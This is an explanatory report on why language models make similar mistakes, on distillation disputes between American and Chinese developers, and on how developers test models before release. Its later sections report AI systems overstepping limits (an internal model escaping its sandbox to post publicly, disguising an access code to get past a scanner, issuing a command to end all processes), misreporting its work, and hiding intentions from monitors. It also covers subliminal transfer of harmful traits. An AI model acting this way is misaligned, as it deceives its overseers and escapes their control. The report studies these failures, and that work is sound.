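Jo and colleagues addressed this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams and the source of the S-shaped curve for test-taking. From a table of which models got which questions right, a program estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. It then uses these estimates to calculate each model's chance of answering each question correctly. The researchers subtract that chance from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the differences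 for two models tend to be high on the same questions and low on the same questions, the models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulties can explain.

The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, which turned the 14,042 HELM questions into 56,168 items. A model succeeded on an item by choosing a right option or avoiding a wrong one, so a tempting wrong option counted as a difficult item. They applied the method to slightly different versions of the two leaderboard datasets that Kim and colleagues had used. With difficulty held constant, the models still seemed strongly correlated. When difficulty could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

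That result suggests that models share few mistakes beyond those explained by question difficulty, but it may understate the overlap because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model tested has learned the same false fact, they all miss the question about it. The program then rates the question as extremely hard, so their shared failure no longer looks surprising. Adding models that answer correctly lowers the estimated difficulty and makes the shared failure visible.

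Jo and colleagues showed that similar models can seem unrelated when they are compared only with each other. They analysed 57 simple programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which make a prediction by combining many decision trees. Analysed alone, the random forests seemed unrelated, although they all worked in the same way. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other types of program. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with only OpenAI's models and gradually added other companies'.

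No purely statistical test can settle whether models are independent. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline is flexible enough to explain it while treating the models as independent. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand what the baseline may explain. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several defensible baselines, checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them, and investigating when it doesn't.

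The researchers followed their own advice and got different results on the two datasets. On Hugging Face, the models formed two groups that matched neither their overall accuracy nor their strengths in different subjects. The groups seemed to reflect who had made the models and how, so the researchers concluded that at least some of the similarity there is real. On HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models err independently or because they are too alike for the method to detect what they share.

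Goel and colleagues had already concluded that difficulty did not explain their own trend. They sorted the questions by how many models got them right and found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest. Their test differs from the one behind the later, seemingly contradictory result. The method that Jo and colleagues used takes into account whether a question has a wrong option that nearly every model chooses. Sorting by difficulty ignores this, even though two equally hard questions can differ in this way.

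The remaining disagreement is partly about what should count as a shared mistake. Models may agree on a wrong option because the question is badly worded, which reveals little about the models, or because they all learned the same misconception from the same websites, which is the kind of agreement Kim and colleagues were looking for. Item response theory treats both cases as difficulty. The distinction matters less to someone using one model to check another, because the checker will miss the error either way.

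It is also unclear whether agreement on errors would still rise with accuracy under a stricter baseline. Faulty answer keys could produce some of the rise. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and two models give the same correct answer to all five. If both are marked wrong on the same 40 questions, including these five, and choose at random among three wrong options on the other 35, they will agree on about 42% of their supposed errors. If both are marked wrong on only 10, they will agree on about 67%. The more accurate pair would look more alike, even though neither pair shares any misconceptions.

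### What newer measurements add

Models in 2026 still make some of the same mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that errors among 15 leading models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. These figures aren't adjusted for question difficulty, so some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for models in general.

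Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks. To judge whether two models shared too many wrong answers, they compared the pair with how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. If all the models tend to choose the same wrong option, the baseline rises, so a pair that chooses it isn't counted as unusually similar.

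The researchers then tried to predict which pairs would share the most mistakes from how the models write. They collected replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended requests and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, but groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally able groups. Someone who can see only the models' replies can therefore partly predict which pairs will share more mistakes.

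The same baseline would miss a mistake that all 38 models share, for the reason that Jo and colleagues gave.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary exam results may contain little structure. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched the results of 24 models for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if some models lacked a particular piece of knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. After Ali corrected for this preference, only a marginal effect remained, and it seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

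A buyer might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than it seems to. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared error is

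p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this overlap only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues observed nearly the same change in the correlation ρ when they paired models across families instead of within them. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and the rate of shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate model may therefore reduce shared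 errors more than choosing an unrelated one.

Models also often share errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different small models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. At that correlation, averaging 30 models reduces error less than averaging two independent models would. An audit found possible faults in the answer key for 5.5% of the items, but removing those items made little difference, so faulty answers were not the main cause of the shared errors.

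### Correlated forecasting errors

Having several models check one another would be especially useful for forecasts, because the outcomes aren't known yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

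The figure is less striking than it looks, because some correlation is built into the calculation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people who know nothing independently pick a random number between 40% and 60% for each question, and half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

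Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the public forecasts on Metaculus moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, no clear influence from the models remained, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

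### Stories, metaphors and single words

Models may respond in the same way even to requests that have no wrong answer. The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the replies formed two main groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver, and warned that such uniformity could narrow human creativity in the long run.

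*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the claim and found that the original study's baselines were weak. The original study used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1. It treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. For comparison, it used replies to completely different requests, which typically score about 0.11. Almost any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher, because they share a topic and a format.

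Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. A reply that called time a river and one that called it a thief could therefore count as convergence. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But nobody can tell how unusual that is without human replies to the same requests, and people have described time as a river since ancient times.

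The re-analysis still found that models give similar replies. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80% of the metaphors included a river. Of the 2,150 original replies they obtained, 90% included a river and only 3% involved weaving. They corrected the description of the replies from two large groups to one dominant idea and many rare ones. Asking for more original metaphors made the replies more varied by the numerical measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

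*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words, which either match or don't, and so avoided the problem of scoring similarity. The October 2026 version put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Oak was 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer was 95% for tools. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. The exceptions were also alike. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

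Unlike the metaphor study, the census has a human comparison. For 20 of the categories, earlier researchers had recorded the first answer that people gave, and the models were more uniform than people in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people, for example, named oak first. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. But these students were probably less varied than people in general, so a broader group might have made the models look even more uniform.

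Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved towards the common answers, while several fifth-generation Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing models of the same size class. A model's default settings also affect how conventional its answers are. Of 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

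## How training data makes models alike or different

Two companies' models may give the same answers because both learned from the same public text, or because one learned from the other's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation became the subject of a dispute between governments in 2026. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of collecting well over 100 million exchanges with American models without permission, and the Chinese government calls the accusations groundless.

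### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models to train its next chatbot, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million more since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

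Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed account. It names seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
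| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' conversations with them.

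The totals don't measure how much each company's model learned, because the exchanges had several purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and also had Claude grade its models' answers and write training tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build the software in which its own models practise. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, some customers who compared Moonshot's Kimi with Claude were getting Claude's replies from both.

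A joint advisory issued in September by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) goes further. It says that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". It names six companies, including StepFun, which is not among the seven that Anthropic named.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce first responded to the charges after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It said they lacked "any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be copies, and that some already led the world. In September it called distillation a neutral and common technique and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes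 U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The accused companies have said less. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

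The ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. But Moonshot offers Kimi's weights for download, while Anthropic forbids the practice it describes and blocks access from China. The complaint is about fraud and broken terms of use as well as the technique.

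The ministry's argument about timing is weaker. It might show that a Chinese model wasn't copied from the newest American one, but Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, some of which had been available for months. The main weakness of the American case is that the evidence consists largely of the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

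### What a student model copies

To distil a model from its text alone, a developer first collects requests, then records the stronger "teacher" model's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer removes bad answers and trains the "student" model to predict the rest one token at a time. If the teacher answered a request x with the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, training reduces

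L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.11. The formula rewards imitation of everything in the answer. A correct step in a proof, a favourite phrase and a false date all count in the same way.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, groups of tokens that recur in the teacher's text come to recur in the student's. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

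The student learns only from the teacher's collected answers. It doesn't see the other words the teacher nearly chose, and it learns little about how the teacher would answer requests that nobody sent. Filters that run outside the teacher can't be copied from its answers. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over, and that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the answers hardly touch on those subjects, because general reasoning improves. It cites its own research for this but gives no figures.

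Safeguards can also influence which model a rival copies. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff tried to copy hacking skills from its Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It says they then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought these were less protected.

Lambert doubts that distillation explains as much of the Chinese models' ability as the agencies believe. Distillation is most useful early in post-training, when a model is learning to reason or entering a new field such as research physics. A typical distillation set has about a million requests with good answers. Developers must then do much more work, above all reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program rewards success. As companies have expanded this later stage, the share of final performance that comes from distillation has fallen.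 The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and teams that publish their methods have struggled to get better results by switching to the strongest available teachers.

Lambert, writing before the September figures appeared, described the known samples for reinforcement learning as very small. The new totals weaken that point, but a large number of exchanges doesn't show a large effect. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and no accused company has published such a test.

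### Tracing sameness back to the first training

Models can also become alike without any copying. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models' tendency to give the same few answers to open-ended requests begins in pre-training and that post-training brings it out. Many other researchers attribute the tendency to post-training.

One experiment used four open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of post-training. Each version answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. After the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity score above 0.7. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, raised the scores only modestly. The scores alone are weak evidence that the answers shared ideas, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies with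 quite different ideas can also score about 0.7. The comparison between stages is better evidence, and it shows that most of the similarity was present before any training with rewards.

The first stage could have created the habit or exposed one that already existed. To find out, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no post-training, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually use for them. The trained model still favoured one image for every subject except hope. It hadn't learned these preferences from the 30 metaphors, so they probably came from pre-training.

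The researchers then added one metaphor for each subject and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. Implausible images had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

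One example seems to be enough for post-training to strengthen an answer a model already favours, but teaching it a new one takes several. Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their results don't quite support the second claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times. Seven examples are less than 1% of the training set, and a commercial developer with millions of examples could easily repeat an idea that often.

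The last experiment tested three models that had been pre-trained but not post-trained. When they completed the sentence "Time is …", Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put the chatbot-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, Llama chose a river 87% of the time. OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 chose a thief 76% of the time. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

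Pre-training seems to produce a few likely answers, while post-training narrows the choice and can change which answer is most likely. In the Llama family, the most common image sometimes differed before and after post-training. The study does not say what percentage of the effect comes from each stage, and the two stages are not clearly separated. Qwen3, for example, needed less prompting to settle on an answer, perhaps because its pre-training data already contained chatbot conversations.

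The evidence is also narrow. The training experiments used one small model and five subjects, and the researchers did not examine the pre-training text itself, though a preliminary check suggested that its most common phrases do not simply become the favourites. Still, the results suggest that likeness is not proof of distillation, since two companies' models may both produce rivers and shadows even if neither company has used the other's models.

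### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait that isn't visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

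Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher model had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. When a student was trained on that teacher's filtered numbers, about 10% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, including one that recommended murder.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

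Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the input is about. If the two began with different weights, their outputs also differ because of their starting points, and the step may go in any direction. The proof covers only a single small step, while real training takes many.

Later work confirmed the effect in other models but found it fragile. Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it depends on the few places in the text where teachers with different biases would produce different tokens, and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But Gisler, He and Qiu found in 2026 that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text.

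This is fairly reassuring for a company that distils a rival's model. The student and teacher usually have different base models, so the student should mainly inherit defects that are visible in the teacher's answers, and a careful filter can remove some of those. The danger is greater inside a company that uses one version of a model to train the next, or among the many products built on one open-weight model. In these cases, a developer could read every line of the training data, find nothing wrong and still pass on a defect.

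### Data that rivals lack

Private data might differentiate models even if public text and copied answers make them alike, and developers spend heavily on it. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 share offering that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Spending has since spread to training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program checks the results. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments within a year.

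A company can pay to train a model on its own data without gaining a lasting advantage. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, taking about half of the training text from its financial archive. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, answered 76% of questions correctly on a test of reasoning about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was a much stronger model overall, so the archive may still have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to close the gap.

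Licensed text is also seldom exclusive. Reddit, for example, sold access to both Google and OpenAI. Expert-written tasks and environments are easier to keep secret, but the skills they teach show up in a model's answers to paying customers, which competitors can collect. Lambert thinks such imitation is most useful when a model enters a field where a rival is far ahead. Still, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's models have been unusually good at software for several generations, which suggests that some advantages last, though nobody outside the company can say how much of that advantage comes from data.

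Records of how people use models are probably the hardest data to buy, because they show what people actually ask for. Lambert says finding good requests is now often harder than getting good answers. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model for free, and then extended the offer, partly to gather developers' requests and run them through Claude. The requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. A company can therefore use data from a popular product to improve the next one, but doing so reduces its customers' privacy.

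### Data that shape conduct

Training data also affect how a model behaves when it could do harm. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). The models sometimes misbehaved on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training them on similar cases improved their scores on that test but not their conduct in separate audits.

Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though it had practised giving advice rather than resisting temptation itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

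Two developers could train on different data and reach the same safety score, yet have models that behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell whether a model learned the reasons for safe behaviour or was trained for the test.

### What outsiders can find out

Developers reveal little about what they train on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

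When developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence. A model that calls itself Claude may have trained on Claude's answers, but it may also have picked up the name from conversations that people posted online. Tieman and Markou found that similar writing predicts shared mistakes to some extent, but it does not show where the similarity came from. Fortier and colleagues could separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training only because the developers had released versions of their models from before and after each stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release those versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on them.

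## How developers test models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it, decides whether the results are good enough, and usually publishes some of them in a document called a system card. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model, though more capable than its predecessor, had done worse on tests of conduct. OpenAI based this decision on its own tests and its own standard for passing them, so another company with the same model might have released it.

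### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the news, reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem "scope authorization". The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day the news broke, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t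 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

When an agent takes an action nobody requested and leaves it out of its report, each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a shop asks an agent to correct a customer's address, and the agent also deletes an account that looks like a duplicate. The shop can restore the account if the agent reports the deletion, but if it reports only the new address, the shop may not find out until the customer complains.

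Jain's public statements include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The tests probably resembled those for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys warnings, whether it deceives users about its code, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated its employees' use of Codex to forecast misbehaviour. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, ran their own alignment tests.

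After an incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it goes beyond what it is authorised to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement that called the model OpenAI's most aligned, reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet OpenAI withheld the next version within the month, partly because it exceeded its scope. A perfect score on a test modelled on one incident is therefore weak evidence about other situations, and it does not measure the next version, which has had different training.

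### Choosing the pass mark

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a formal procedure for models with dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions, which don't require outside approval.

A model can pass a test by luck because it does not behave the same way every time. If a developer runs 200 test tasks and allows at most four violations (2%), a model that breaks the rules in 3% of tasks on average will still pass 28% of the time. If the developer tests five such versions, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes. A developer that keeps revising a model until it passes should therefore test the final version again on new tasks.

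Developers can also change the pass mark. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. A model that would have passed in the spring might therefore have failed in September without being any worse. Stricter thresholds can't fully explain GPT-6.1 Astra's result, though, since Jain said the model had regressed from its predecessor.

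### Failures that the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and it soon misbehaved in ways that none of the existing tests had caught.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the contest's rules called for entries on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. OpenAI had put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its entry. OpenAI quickly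 closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access code in its commands and blocked it. The model then split the code into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The model was honest but went far beyond its authority, so a test for deception alone would have missed the problem.

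OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

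One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran. This counts as a minor failure only if severity means the harm an action did, rather than the harm it could have done. The replays also covered only places where the model had already gone wrong, so they could not reveal new kinds of failure.

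OpenAI reports that improving a model's performance on tests drawn from real incidents made the model safer in actual use. Kutasov and colleagues had less success with a similar approach at Anthropic, perhaps because their test used fictional dilemmas instead of real working sessions. If so, a company with many monitored users has an advantage in testing as well as in training data.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

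OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day of the cancellation it also published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. (The cancellation did not apply to everything numbered 6.1, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.)

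*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially agentic ones, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have largely reversed the regression in scope, but at least one problem with honest reporting remained. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without the cancelled model's scores.

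The company also found that the new model was easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Some of the improvement since September may therefore come from the product around the model.

Mowshowitz doubts that equal scores mean equal safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score overstates how well it behaves in use, and the overstatement grows as it gets better at detecting them. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. At least for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's evidence on hiding intentions from its monitors came largely from tests in which researchers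 told the model to hide them.

Users have complained about the released model too. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to it, most of them negative. Mowshowitz finds that the model often expands a task beyond what the user wanted, a fault similar to the one that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra's failure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company has more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

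### How the test setup alters a score

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same questions. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. At launch, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

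A setup is the software that connects the model to the game. It can determine how the model sees the board, how many past moves it can see, and whether it can take notes. Suppose a model learns on its third move that red tiles are deadly, but the software shows it only the last 20 moves. By move 30, it may have to learn this again unless it can take notes.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to it, which is useful information for customers who will use it that way, and 70.3% under the same conditions as its competitors. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in another post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so Anthropic's model was ahead under equal conditions. Comparing 100% with 79% would make OpenAI's model appear to be ahead, but adapted software might raise Claude's score as well.

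The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed at 30% of the games. Under the rules at launch, the score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1, where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the model used. A model that finished every level but needed 20% more actions than the baseline would score 69%. A setup that merely helps a model avoid wasted moves can therefore raise its score a great deal.

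Comparing versions is just as risky. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anyone who compared that with the later score of 70.3% without checking the test setups might conclude that the newer model was much worse.

Tests of conduct have the same weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on the scope test without the product's safeguards, so the result describes the model alone rather than the product a customer would have used.

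### When rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests on each other's public models so that each would rely less on its own tests. Both relaxed some safeguards on their models for the exercise, and they published the findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced all six.

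The largest difference appeared when OpenAI tested the models on factual questions without web search. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models could detect their own uncertainty, but said that refusing so often made them less useful and that their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

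Which company did better depends on how refusals are scored. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a second answers all 100 and gets 45 right and 55 wrong. The second model ranks higher on a test that counts only right answers and lower on one that counts only wrong answers.

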